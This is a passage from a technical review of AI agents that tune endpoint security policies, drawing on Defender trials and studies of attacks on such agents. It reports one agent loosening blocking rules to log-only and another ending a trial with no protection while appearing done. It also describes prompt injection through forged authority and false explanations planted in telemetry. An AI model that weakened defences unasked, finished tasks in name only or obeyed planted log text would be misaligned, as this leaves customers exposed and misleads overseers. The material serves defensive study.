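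After two rounds, all three controls were blocking. In round 3, the agent moved both ASR rules back to log-only, and the trial ended because the software found no further candidates. On a customer's network, the two rules would have recorded attacks without stopping them, until somebody noticed or the agent ran again.

The cost of the last round appears to include turning on LSA protection a second time. Two moves from block to log-only account for 0.08, and the remaining 0.33 is exactly the cost of switching a control from off to block. Either the feature had not stayed on after round 1 or the system no longer had it recorded as on, and Prinos and Brush do not say which. If LSA protection was off during round 2, the gate was also using incorrect information about the defence.

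The paper also does not explain why the gate allowed the two rules to be loosened. Its tables list the cost of every round but not the game value, so readers cannot check the calculation. LSA protection may have made the credential-theft rule redundant in the model, in which case loosening it did little harm. That would not explain the remote-command rule, which covers a different step. The model's best attack route may have avoided both rules, so that loosening them left its value unchanged, as in the three-route example. Alternatively, the estimates may reflect the telemetry, in which the credential-theft rule fired mostly on harmless processes, and the rule may therefore have had little effect in the model. Claude may also have proposed something else, with the gate substituting these changes, because the published list does not separate an agent's proposals from the gate's substitutes.

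The repair depends on which explanation applies. If a rule is redundant, nothing needs fixing. If the model has underestimated a route, its probabilities need improving, and if the telemetry is misleading, the counting method needs improving. An administrator who found the two rules in log-only mode would need to know which case applied before deciding whether to switch them back.

It is also unclear what the agent gained, since nobody in the lab could have complained about the rules. Letting attacks continue produces more records of what an attacker would do next, which could reduce the defender's uncertainty and so improve the combined score. If this explains the agent's behaviour, it gave up protection for information, which is sensible in a laboratory but questionable on a network with real intruders.

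### How Cisco's agent finished without protecting anything

In Pair 4, Cisco's model made only one change, setting LSA protection to "disable". The feature was already off, so the change had a cost of 0.00 and no effect. The software then found no remaining candidates and ended the trial with no protective rules on. Claude started from the same baseline and switched all three controls to block.

The gate approved the move because a change that does nothing is within budget, comes from the catalogue and cannot help the attacker. It is less clear why the trial stopped. Prinos and Brush define this stopping condition as the point where every compatible policy is already deployed, but none had been deployed, and Claude's trial shows that at least three were available. Cisco's model had made the same empty move at the start of its other three trials, each time together with a real change, and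 those trials continued.

A gate that checks only for harm will let an agent do nothing indefinitely. For a customer who had stopped tuning by hand because an agent was supposed to do it, this could be as damaging as a bad change, and harder to notice. All eight trials ended with the same message, that no candidates remained, so a reader could not tell from it whether a network had three controls in force or none.

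In Pair 4, Cisco's model stayed within the catalogue, as Claude Haiku 4.5 had in the May tests, but still left the network unprotected. However, one trial is not enough to rank the two models. Cisco's model finished with all three controls in block mode in the other three pairs, whereas Claude did so in only two of four trials.

### Most of the blocks came from Microsoft's own layer

Defender's autonomous layer ran throughout the trials at its default setting of full automation, and the agents could not change it. Prinos and Brush counted its blocks separately from those made by the ASR rules that the agents had deployed. The agent's rules made 30 of 1,624 blocks (1.8%) in the trials with Claude and 21 of 3,134 (0.7%) in the trials with Cisco's model. The autonomous layer made the rest.

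The split between blocks made by the agent's rules and by the autonomous layer varied widely. In Claude's Pair 3 trial, the agent's rules made five of the seven blocks (71%), a high share only because the autonomous layer made just two. In Pair 2, Cisco's agent made three blocks and the autonomous layer made 1,563.

These percentages do not measure how much protection each layer provided. Once the autonomous layer has contained an account, it can refuse that account's attempts to open files or connect to other machines, and every refusal counts as a block. One decision can therefore add hundreds of blocks. Defender, by contrast, merges repeated ASR events from the same process within an hour. The count also has no column for LSA protection, so the agents probably received no credit for any credential theft it prevented.

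The two layers also act on different parts of an attack. The agents' ASR rules covered stealing credentials and running commands. The autonomous layer responded to movement between machines, data collection, and DCSync, a technique in which an intruder poses as a domain controller to obtain passwords. A customer who removed the ASR rules because they produced only 1% of the blocks would leave the earlier steps that those rules covered to other controls.

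In every attack where the autonomous layer contained anyone, it contained essentially one account, the one through which NodeZero had first entered. It took no action against the administrator accounts, machine accounts and several ordinary user accounts that NodeZero also used. An intruder with other credentials can carry on despite thousands of blocks against one account, so a high block count can overstate the protection.

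The number in NodeZero's own record is much smaller. Of its 2,388 actions, it classed 15 as cases where it had delivered a program to a machine but something prevented the program from running. This narrow definition leaves out most of what containment does. Defender logged a block within five minutes of 13 of these cases and nothing for the other two. Prinos and Brush conclude that 13% of such interventions are missing from Defender's telemetry. With only 15 cases, the true share could easily be a few per cent or a third, but the finding shows that some blocks are missing from the records a tuning agent would check.

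An organisation that judged a tuning agent by the total number of blocks would risk giving it credit for the work of Microsoft's software, which accounts for most of them. If the total rose, the agent would appear to be working even if its changes hadn't caused the rise. An agent that learned from the total would also wrongly attribute the rise to its own changes.

### What the credential-theft rule caught

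The credential-theft rule produced 55 events while NodeZero made 370 attempts to extract credentials. The remote-command rule produced 47 events against 66 attempts to run commands. Many of the events had nothing to do with the attacker, and some blocks of the attacker may be missing, so the ratios of events to attempts (15% and 71%) are not success rates.

No event from either rule fell within 60 seconds of a matching attack step. The typical gap was between eight and 24 minutes, partly because each hourly entry carries the time of the first event in that hour, as Microsoft documents. For example, if a rule blocks the same process at 10:02, 10:20 and 10:50, and only the 10:20 block involved the attacker, the record contains a single event at 10:02, 18 minutes before the attack.

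This probably hides real successes for the remote-command rule. Of its 47 events, 19 concerned a Windows process that NodeZero started again for each WMI command, and others concerned programs that NodeZero planted. The rule was therefore evidently affecting the attacker's activity, perhaps more often than the log shows.

Hourly merging explains the credential-theft rule's results less well. An attack tool running as its own process should produce at least one event an hour under its own name. Instead, 38 of the 55 events (69%) came from svchost.exe, which runs Windows background services, and four came from Azure's management software. The remaining 13 came from other programs, including the command prompt and PowerShell. Elsewhere in the paper, Prinos and Brush say that the rule fired only on harmless activity, 89% of it from svchost.exe and 11% from Azure's software. The two breakdowns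 cannot both describe the same events. Intruders routinely work through the command prompt and PowerShell, so some of the 13 events may have been attacks.

Even a reliable count would be weak evidence of how well the rule works alone. According to the published list of changes, no agent ever had the rule in block mode without LSA protection, which may have stopped NodeZero before the rule could block it. The 370 attempts also seem to include attacks made while the rule was off, since Prinos and Brush give the figure for all eight trials and the rule was never on in Cisco's Pair 4 trial. A fair test would run the same attack with only the rule, only LSA protection, both and neither.

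Some other totals do not match either. The two rules' events add up to 102, twice the 51 ASR blocks in the attribution results, and Prinos and Brush do not reconcile the numbers. They also give the number of attacks after the baselines as 16 in one place and 19 in another, although 20 attacks minus four baselines leaves 16. These discrepancies are far too small to change the finding that the autonomous layer made most of the recorded blocks, but the 15% figure is not reliable enough for setting the probabilities in an attack graph.

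### A product that changed its behaviour without new settings

Prinos and Brush ran a baseline attack against the same lab on 18 May and again on 20 May, both times with no policies deployed. Defender's autonomous layer produced 111 containment events in the first attack and 991 in the second, almost nine times as many. Some types of containment also appeared that were not in the earlier records.

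A change in Microsoft's software could account for this, but so could alerts left over from earlier attacks in the lab. Prinos and Brush found in early trials that unresolved alerts from one attack raised a machine's risk score, which made the autonomous layer more aggressive during the next. At one point the layer contained accounts and isolated machines so quickly that several consecutive attacks produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush began fully clearing alerts and risk scores between runs only after Pair 2, so leftover alerts probably explain part of the rise from 111 to 991. The baselines after the clean-up were much lower, at 2 and 71.

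The product's response still varied after the clean-up. Cisco's agent changed nothing in Pair 4, so its trial was an accidental control experiment, with a baseline attack and a further attack run under identical settings after the clean-up. Containment events rose from 71 in the first attack to 924 in the second. This is better evidence of drift than the two baselines in May, because neither the agent's policies nor a known backlog of alerts can explain it. However, NodeZero varies its route between attacks, and a different route may have caused the rise.

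The same problem would arise for an agent on a customer's network, where it would be harder to detect. If the agent tightens a rule and containments fall by half in the next test, the rule may have stopped the attack earlier, or the autonomous layer may have acted less often that day. One attack per round is too few to tell which explanation is right, even if the software calculates everything correctly.

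### Whether the agents improved the defence

The table compares each trial's baseline attack with its final one. "Prevented" is the share of matched attack events in which Defender recorded any prevention.

| Trial | Final settings | Prevented, before and after | Containment events, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, Claude | LSA protection blocking, both ASR rules log-only | 2.6%, 0.8% | 991, 305 |
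| Pair 1, Cisco | All three blocking | 2.6%, 15.4% | 991, 303 |
| Pair 2, Claude | All three blocking | 0.0%, 10.3% | 111, 387 |
| Pair 2, Cisco | All three blocking | 0.0%, 0.0% | 111, 86 |
| Pair 3, Claude | Credential-theft rule and LSA protection blocking | 2.9%, 2.3% | 2, 2 |
| Pair 3, Cisco | All three blocking | 2.9%, 2.9% | 2, 12 |
| Pair 4, Claude | All three blocking | 3.2%, 2.2% | 71, 34 |
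| Pair 4, Cisco | None on | 3.2%, 3.8% | 71, 924 |

The prevention rate rose in three trials, fell in three and stayed the same in two. In Pair 2, both agents started from the same baseline and arrived at the same settings, yet Defender prevented 10.3% of events in one final attack and none in the other. In Pair 4, the network with nothing switched on finished with a higher rate than the network with three controls blocking. The rate varies more between attacks than between settings, so the Pair 4 result is not evidence that the controls did harm.

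The drop to 0.8% in Claude's Pair 1 trial may have come from loosening two rules, but the same noise makes it unsafe to conclude that. The table also counts events, not stolen accounts or captured machines, and a determined attacker who is blocked may generate many more events by trying again. The trials therefore provide no good evidence that the agents strengthened or weakened the defence. They do show that, while the gate works as designed, one agent can loosen rules that were blocking attacks and another can finish without doing anything.

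Prinos and Brush acknowledge most of these limits. They used one EDR, one lab and one attacker, NodeZero, which always started with the same stolen credentials. They recommend reporting the agent's contribution alongside the autonomous layer's, and repeating experiments with individual parts switched off.

Other researchers have found ways to reduce the noise, but they used simpler products. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes trials of agents that respond to attacks through Wazuh, an open-source security tool. Each two-hour trial started from the same saved copy of the network, and one of the agents did nothing, which provided a baseline for judging the others. A do-nothing agent would have been just as useful in the Defender trials. Restoring a saved copy would have helped less, because some of Defender's data on earlier attacks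 is stored in Microsoft's cloud.

### Whether other trials measured harm to normal work

Trials of related systems report higher success rates, though they measured success differently. In *SHIELDS*, Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that harden Linux servers against a US military security checklist. One agent writes a fix, two others review it, and a scanner checks whether the problem is gone. The best model fixed 110 of 150 findings (73%) on the largest test machine, but only four of 13 on the smallest. The largest of the six models, with more than three times as many parameters as the best one, fixed only 37 of the 150.

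The 73% also depends on what counts as a finding. Hamara and colleagues say that the largest machine started with about 250, but their results cover 150. If the system set the other 100 aside as too risky or otherwise unsuitable, the best run fixed about 44% of what the scan had found. Setting risky findings aside is good practice, particularly for changes to disk partitions that could stop a machine from starting, but somebody still has to deal with them.

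A finding counted as fixed once the scanner stopped reporting it. Nobody attacked the machines, so the trials did not test whether the fixes would stop an intruder. One of the reviewing agents had instructions to check that essential services such as remote login were still running, and to disregard minor warnings. Hamara and colleagues do not report how often a fix broke something. They leave for future work a formal rollback system and reviewers that consider the software a machine is supposed to run.

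The reviewers in SHIELDS also had limited authority. The system is described as requiring both reviewers to approve a fix before the agent applies it, but under the published instructions, the agent proceeds with its best plan after three rejections. The gate in the Defender trials is much stricter because it is a separate program that an agent cannot overrule.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tests agents that investigate a suspected attack and submit a report in a fixed format. Software then blocks a network address only if the report is complete and requests an approved action. In 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack, the system contained the attack 13 times, between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first instructions. In four trials the model failed to submit a valid report, and in one it decided that there was no confirmed attack. Each failed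 trial ended with seven infected machines and four stolen files, compared with one infected machine and no stolen files in each successful trial.

The choice of model made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its trials, and the older GPT-4o mini did so in two of six. As in Pair 4, the software prevented a weak model from taking an unapproved action but could not ensure that it responded usefully. The 13 successes are weak evidence of how an agent would manage lasting policies, because the attack was the same every time and blocking a network address is a response to a single incident.

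All 13 blocks that the PocketAgents system applied hit the attacker's address and port, including a case in which the same address also carried legitimate monitoring traffic on another port. But every trial contained an attack. Barbieri and colleagues did not test the agents on a network that was busy but not under attack, and they state that they cannot estimate how often the agents would block legitimate traffic. An agent that blocked something whenever it received an alert could do well in such a test and still badly disrupt an office network.

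*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that harm. Its language-model agents wrote new settings for firewalls, switches and routers on an emulated network, and the system then repeated the original attack. A change counted as a success only if the attack made less progress and two connections still worked, one between machines on the local network and one to a website. Of 1,782 attempts, the agents succeeded in 46.7% when several of them divided the work and criticised each other's drafts. A single agent with the same model and tools succeeded in 10.7%.

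More than half of the changes either cut a connection or failed to slow the attack, which is a good reason to try them on an emulator first. Frydman and colleagues leave it to people to deploy changes on a real network. Their check for disruption is minimal. A change that stopped the payroll program from reaching its database would pass if the local machines could still contact each other and the website still loaded.

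## Experiments in which attackers feed the tuning system false data

The attackers in these trials tried to break into machines but did not try to mislead the agent defending them. A real intruder has good reason to do both, because a tuning agent bases its changes on telemetry that includes the intruder's own activity. Anyone who can produce enough of the right events can influence the next policy without access to the agent or the policy console.

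The attacker also chooses some of the text in the telemetry. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system that uses decoys to investigate intrusions, notes that cloud services record file names and request details word for word, as they should, so a language model that reads the log also reads the attacker's words. The system's designers had identified this risk to their own agent but had not yet dealt with it. An intruder who already controls some machines can also tamper with the telemetry itself. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an attacker who can drop, delay, replay or invent part of it.

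An attacker may feed the agent false data to make it loosen a rule. In a hypothetical example, a rule has blocked 40 actions, 20 of them harmless, and the agent has left it unchanged. If the attacker triggers another 160 blocks that appear harmless, the apparent share of harmless blocks rises from 50% to 90%, and the rule seems to obstruct mostly legitimate work. The attacker may instead try to make the agent block legitimate work, so that the defence itself causes the damage. If the agent is a language model, the attacker can also pursue either aim by hiding instructions or false explanations in logged text. This may take only one entry, whereas distorting the statistics takes many.

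### Allergy attacks on earlier automated defences

Attacks that make a defence disrupt legitimate work are about twenty years old. In the mid-2000s, researchers were building systems that detected new worms (programs that spread by themselves) and automatically generated signatures (patterns used to filter out matching traffic). Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described how an attacker could make such a system generate signatures that matched normal traffic. The system would then block that traffic, much as an allergic person's immune system reacts to harmless pollen.

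One defence is to compare each new signature with a stored sample of normal traffic and discard any that match. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that this fails when normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice, and they devised two attacks that the comparison cannot stop. A sample can fall short because last month's traffic does not include a web page that the company will publish tomorrow. Thirty days of log-only data have the same weakness, since they may not include a program that runs once a quarter. If an attacker pushed an agent towards blocking that program, the agent would find no evidence in the data against doing so.

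Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) studied how attackers could mislead signature generators by supplying malicious training data. They observed that the first generation of these systems had been highly successful against worms not designed to fool them. Similarly, spam had consisted of straightforward sales pitches until automatic filters became common. Today's tuning agents are at a similarly early stage, and their results may get worse once attackers have a reason to study them.

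### False explanations in operations logs

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested this kind of attack on language-model agents that keep online services running. When something goes wrong, these agents read the telemetry, look for the cause and propose or apply a fix. The attacker had no privileged account and did not know which agent or model the target used. The attacker used only the public website to trigger errors that placed a false explanation and a harmful fix in the telemetry.

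The experiment covered three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes, such as downgrading to a software version with a known vulnerability. The agent chose the attacker's fix in 90% of 180 trials. A separate language model judged whether the agent's fix matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes. The 90% figure counts harmful proposals rather than completed break-ins, but an unattended agent would go on to apply its proposal.

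The success rate depended partly on what each application recorded. The attack succeeded in 82% of trials on a hotel-booking system, even though outsiders could insert text only into records of web addresses, which garbled the text. It succeeded in 97% of trials on a social network that recorded more of the outsiders' text.

Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard attacks, mostly variations on telling the model to ignore its rules. None succeeded, and the agent recognised about half of the attempts as malicious. The false explanations probably worked because they resembled what the agent was looking for, a cause and a remedy. Microsoft's and Meta's detectors for malicious prompts missed all of the false explanations, and a third detector, DataSentinel, caught 15%.

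A tuning agent is more likely to run on a schedule than in response to an alarm. Pasquini and colleagues also tested scheduled runs, using the agent and model that had been hardest to deceive, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15. In earlier studies they cite, attackers also steered automated network defenders by altering telemetry, but only after compromising part of the network. Agents that read logged text have made the attack possible from outside the network.

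GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and the newer GPT-4.1 was deceived less often (84%) than GPT-4o (96%). Current models would probably resist these particular attacks better. It is less clear whether they would resist attacks written for them. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) had one language model keep rewriting emails until an email assistant sent a message that its user had not authorised. This worked in 96.7% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant, compared with under 1% for emails that had not been rewritten. The best emails, unchanged, also deceived GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of scenarios. An attacker would get slower feedback from a tuning agent than from an email assistant, but could still learn something by checking whether a rule had stopped blocking.

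### A cheap defence that suits endpoints less well

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence. Before the agent goes live, their software finds the telemetry fields that outsiders can write to. It then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12", before the agent reads them. The researchers repeated their attacks against agents with this protection, and every attack failed. On a set of ordinary faults, the protected agent did almost as well as the unprotected one, succeeding in 17 of 36 runs compared with 18.

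The defence works only for fields that the software has found, and it does not help against an attacker who can tamper with the agent's other inputs. It also depends on the premise that text written by outsiders is of little use for diagnosing faults. On an endpoint, however, much of the evidence about whether a block was justified is in file names, command lines and account names. An agent that sees only "Program#12" can count how often the program triggered a rule but cannot tell whether it is the payroll program or an attack tool. A trusted lookup of the program's digital signature would restore some of that information.

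Removing the text does not remove false events either. In the constructed example, the 160 extra blocks would remain after every name was replaced with a label. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to transfer readily to AI systems in security operations, but left that for future research.

### Forged authority in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini in the role of a security analyst. The model read artificial log entries about attacks and had to label them, summarise them or recommend a response. The attacker had no credentials and could only add text to fields that the defender records anyway. Each combination of attack, task and defence included 120 malicious entries.

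Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never changed a label, but text made to look like a message from a security administrator led the model to label 68% of the malicious entries harmless. Text that imitated the log's structure caused the model to omit or play down the attack in 96% of its summaries. A tuning agent that worked from such summaries would start with evidence of the attack missing or played down.

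The table shows how often attacks succeeded under each defence. The last column averages all four kinds of attack and all three tasks.

| Defence | Forged authority, labelling | Forged authority, recommending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 34% | 26.6% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 15% | 11% | 17.3% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 22% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Marking and a fixed list of answers | 33% | 20% | 11.8% |

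The last row is the closest to an action catalogue, because the model could recommend only one of three prewritten responses. The fixed list lowered the average but made forged authority more effective than it was with marking alone. The increase for labelling, from 15% to 33%, is too large to be chance, though the increase for recommendations, from 11% to 20%, could be. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the list constrains only the answer, and the false claim has already influenced the model by then.

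GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and real logs are messier than artificial ones. Pandey and Bhujang also give a reason not to apply their percentages to other models. Their simulated analyst, based on earlier published results, predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of the malicious entries, but the figure was zero with the real model.

### What an action catalogue stops

Restricting a tuning agent to a list of approved changes prevents much of the harm it could do when deceived, but not all of it. Two of the three fixes in the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, installing software from the attacker's source and returning to a vulnerable version, do not exist in a catalogue of Defender policies. The third, weakening a security setting, is still possible if the catalogue includes "off" as an option.

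In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove that even a completely deceived penetration-testing agent stays within written limits if a monitor checks every action against them before it happens. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's reasons, so it holds for a hijacked model as well as an honest one. However, because the monitor doesn't consider those reasons, it allows a permitted action even when the agent chose it based on false information. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the written limits.

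Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, limited a language model to six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or disabling an account, in a security product that collects alerts from endpoints. Ordinary software writes the command and checks the target. They acknowledge that an attacker can still influence the choice of action and target.

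In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, which the system recorded but did not carry out. The model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. Once it named an unusable target, which the software would have rejected. In the other four cases, an intruder was misusing a valid account, and the model proposed blocking an address instead of disabling the account. Koutidis and colleagues count this error as contained because blocking an address is on the approved list. But the intruder could have used the account again from another address.

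A check on the target has a similar gap. Barbieri and colleagues tested agents that could act only against targets that appeared in the telemetry. This restriction prevents action against an address the model invented, but an attacker who can make a legitimate address appear in the telemetry could still get the agent to act against it. Barbieri and colleagues treat the telemetry source as trustworthy and did not test compromised logs.

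*Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents' actions and lists the observation channels among the things that must be trusted. The gate relies on game value, which depends on estimates, so false telemetry can mislead the gate as well as the agent. A gate therefore adds protection against false data only if its inputs are harder to falsify than the agent's.

### Filtering the input

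Koutidis and colleagues also put a filter in front of their model. The filter, itself a language model, checks whether a log entry merely describes an attack or contains instructions from the attacker. It raised the share of 200 hostile entries recognised from 25% to 94.5%, and wrongly stopped only one of 1,000 harmless entries. The median time per entry rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. A quicker version took 0.18 seconds but caught only 58% of the hostile entries.

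Fourteen seconds is a long time when an intruder is moving between machines, but an agent that adjusts policies overnight can wait that long, at least for a few thousand entries. The 94.5% offers only limited reassurance, because Koutidis and colleagues took their hostile entries from general collections of prompts for making chatbots misbehave, embedded them in logs, and did not include the plausible false explanations that had got past nearly all the detectors in the earlier study. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, found the same trade-off across 274 papers, with stronger protection consistently requiring more time and computation.

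### Checking claims against independent data

Even a better model or filter cannot distinguish a true report from a false one planted by an intruder if all the evidence available to the tuning agent is identical in both cases. Suppose the agent reads that the credential-theft rule is breaking the payroll program. It must loosen the rule with the same probability, p, whether the report is true or planted. It therefore allows the attack with probability p and refuses a genuine request with probability 1 − p. An agent that loosens the rule 20% of the time stops 80% of the attacks but also refuses 80% of the genuine requests.

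Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a general version of this argument. It applies only where the agent cannot tell the cases apart, which depends on what it can verify. To check the payroll report, the system could run the program on a test machine with the rule in block mode. If the program works, the report is probably false. A staged attack can test a claim that a rule no longer stops attacks. In the Defender trials, NodeZero's record of its attacks supplemented Defender's log, and an outsider would find NodeZero's record much harder to falsify. But staged attacks take time, and each check tests only one kind of claim.

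A second source helps only if the same attacker cannot write to both. A false report that gets past each of two independent checks 30% of the time gets past both 9% of the time, but the figure may stay near 30% if the attacker controls the data that both checks read. Pasquini and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes submit help-desk tickets, so a ticket that agrees with a log entry may not confirm it. A system therefore needs to track who could have written each piece of data. *PIPES* (2026) proposes a defence based on the origin of what an agent observes, and tests it against attackers who control only the fields that an outsider could plausibly write.

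An agent can also cut off its own evidence without an attacker's help. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, an early version of the action for isolating a machine also stopped that machine's security sensor from sending alerts. The agent could no longer see what happened there, and a machine without alerts looks safe. Switching an ASR rule to "off" also removes its records. A separate record of network traffic would still show some of what followed.

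### Limits on how fast an agent can loosen rules

A customer can also limit the damage from false data by capping how many rules an agent may loosen in a given period. The budget in the Defender trials did the reverse by making rules easy to loosen. With a cap of one rule a week, an attacker would have to deceive the agent for half a year to get all 26 rules switched off, and someone would have many chances to notice.

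A cap on how often a tuning agent can change the policy has to cover the policy as a whole. Koutidis and colleagues enforce a waiting period for each combination of rule and target, which prevents a flood of repeated actions. Under the same limit, a tuning agent could avoid the wait by loosening a different rule each time. Even an overall cap would not prevent the first bad change, which may be enough for an intruder.

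Caps also delay genuine repairs. If a software update breaks three business programs under three different rules, a cap of one change a week leaves the third program broken for two weeks. A customer could let the agent exceed the cap after an additional check. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* describes a gate that can block a proposal, turn it into a trial run or refer it to a person. A trial run suits the payroll case. Referral is less certain to help, because the person may be reading the same false telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often added accurate details about the system to the attacker's explanation, which made the explanation more convincing.

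Tightening also needs a cap, because attackers can trick the system into blocking legitimate programs, which is called an allergy attack. The Defender budget already discouraged tightening, but one wrongly blocked payroll program is enough to stop people from being paid.

Slowing the agent down helps most if the customer can trace what went wrong in the meantime. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a diagnostic agent whose work researchers split into four logged stages, so they could find the stage that failed and rerun the process from there with a correction. With similar records, a customer who discovered a false log entry could look up which policy changes had relied on it.

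## Automatic hardening and containment already in use

Microsoft Defender already restricts customers' accounts and machines without prior approval, using the autonomous layer that made most of the blocks in the Defender trials. This layer tightens restrictions when it detects an attack and is supposed to relax them afterwards, whereas a tuning agent looks for better lasting settings. Vendors argue that temporary tightening on strong evidence is the safer kind of automation. Readers can check much of that argument against Microsoft's documentation, but the company's performance figures omit a good deal that a customer would want to know.

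### How full automation became the default

Microsoft first automated malware removal. Defender's automated investigation feature examined an alert, decided which files were malicious and removed them immediately or after a person approved. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, full automation has been the default for customers who joined since 16 August 2020 and have not set up their own device groups.

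Microsoft reported in 2021 that customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers with less automation. Automation probably caused some of that difference, because a file waiting for approval stays on the machine. But the customers chose their own level of automation, and the figure is a count of files removed, not the share of malicious files removed. If the automated group removed 1,400 of 2,000 malicious files and the other group removed all of its 1,000, the automated group would have removed 40% more files but left 600 in place.

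Microsoft later removed the on/off option for automated investigation from Defender's advanced settings. In early September 2026, it also stopped running these investigations as a separate feature on endpoints, according to a notice to administrators (Microsoft, 2026). Detection and response now happen automatically within the antivirus software, and customers' scripts can no longer start an investigation. Reports no longer list the investigations as a separate category, so a customer comparing automatic actions before and after September has to allow for the change in record-keeping.

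### Containing an attack in progress

Attack disruption, the main part of Microsoft's autonomous layer, has wider effects than removing a file because it can lock a person out of their account or disconnect a machine from the network. It combines signals from endpoints, email, accounts and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and restricts them.

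Microsoft uses several kinds of machine learning for this, including neural networks and small language models, but the list of possible responses is short and fixed. *Containing* a user stops the account from signing in to protected machines or opening files on them, but the account stays active. *Disabling* a user suspends the account. Defender can also block communication with a suspicious device, or isolate a compromised one from everything except the security services it needs.

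Device isolation is the newest of these responses and works only on workstations. Microsoft describes its use at QNET, a direct-selling company, where Defender isolated a machine 128 seconds after the first serious alert, taking 102 seconds to decide and 26 to act. If a person had needed ten minutes to approve the isolation, it would have taken about twelve minutes, and the malware could have downloaded more components in that time.

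The 128 seconds may not cover the whole attack, however. In Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, and the first alert came at 09:23:20. The attacker may therefore have had almost an hour on the machine before the 128 seconds began. But a table in the same account lists the malicious program as starting at 09:23:20, which would leave no gap, and Microsoft does not explain the difference.

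### What a customer can switch off

Customers can exempt accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from attack disruption. To turn it off altogether, they have to open a support case and explain why, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. Once it is off, they still receive the alerts, but Defender takes no automatic action.

An organisation could easily misread the approval settings and believe that a person approves every containment. An administrator can set a group of devices to "Semi - require approval for all folders", which Microsoft describes as requiring approval for all remediation actions. However, Microsoft's configuration guide explains that attack disruption still acts on devices at the semi-automatic levels without manual approval. Only the "no automated response" level exempts the group, and it also stops automated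 investigation there.

The guide also warns that Defender can conflict with customers' own automation. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. If Defender disables an account during an attack, the script may re-enable it while the intruder is still using it, even though both programs are working as intended. A tuning agent's gate and catalogue would not prevent a similar conflict, because they check only the agent's own changes.

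Microsoft provides a release button for reversing an action in the incident view and in its Action center. The Action center records past actions and does not show whether a restriction is still in force. A separate status column, still in preview, lists each restriction as active or inactive, but someone has to check it.

### Restricting machines the attacker has not reached

Predictive shielding extends attack disruption to accounts and machines that have not yet been compromised. Microsoft combines data on live activity with a map of the customer's network to predict where the attacker will go next, then restricts those accounts and machines. This resembles the use of attack graphs in Horizon3's game value, but it starts from an intruder Defender has already detected.

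The feature can respond in three ways. It can prevent machines from restarting in Safe Mode, which attackers use to get around security software. It can harden Group Policy, the Windows mechanism administrators use to send settings to many machines at once. It can also contain users whose credentials the attacker has probably seen, by blocking new sessions but leaving existing ones running. User containment is generally available, and the two hardening measures are in preview.

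Microsoft (2026) published a detailed ransomware case in March. The victim was an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices, and the attacker controlled a domain administrator account before the first alert. On the second day, attack disruption blocked five accounts. On the fifth day, the attacker returned with other privileged accounts and created a Group Policy that switched off Defender's protections.

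Defender detected the tampering and paused the spread of new Group Policies. About ten minutes later the attacker, apparently unaware of the pause, tried to distribute ransomware through Group Policy, but no machine was encrypted that way. The attacker also sent ransomware directly over Windows file sharing, which the pause did not cover, and it encrypted some machines before Defender contained the accounts involved.

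The pause, a temporary policy change, probably prevented serious damage, but Microsoft's figures are harder to interpret. It protected about 85% of devices from the first malicious policy, so for the rest it either came too late or did not apply. Microsoft gives 97% in one place as the share of targeted devices it protected and in another as the share of encryption activity it blocked. It also says 700 devices were "saved from encryption". If those 700 are the 97%, about 22 devices were encrypted. But 700 is also the number of devices that applied the pause, and the attacker may not have tried to encrypt all of them.

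A pause on new Group Policies delays the administrators' policies along with the attacker's, including any emergency settings the administrators want to send out during the attack. Microsoft also does not say how long the pause lasted or whether it delayed any legitimate change.

In another case, Microsoft activated predictive shielding halfway through an attack on a public-sector organisation in mid-2025, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Before activation, according to Microsoft, the attacker kept switching to new accounts as Defender blocked old ones, and got into at least 14 servers by trying common passwords. After activation, Defender contained exposed accounts before the attacker could use them. The attacker then broke into three other servers to look for new credentials, and at one point used one of the network's most powerful administrator roles. The attack stopped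 on 28 July.

The change in the attacker's behaviour fits Microsoft's explanation that containment was working. But attack disruption was active throughout, and the defenders presumably learned more about the intruder over the weeks, so it is impossible to tell from one attack how much of the change was due to containment.

### The announcements of autumn 2026

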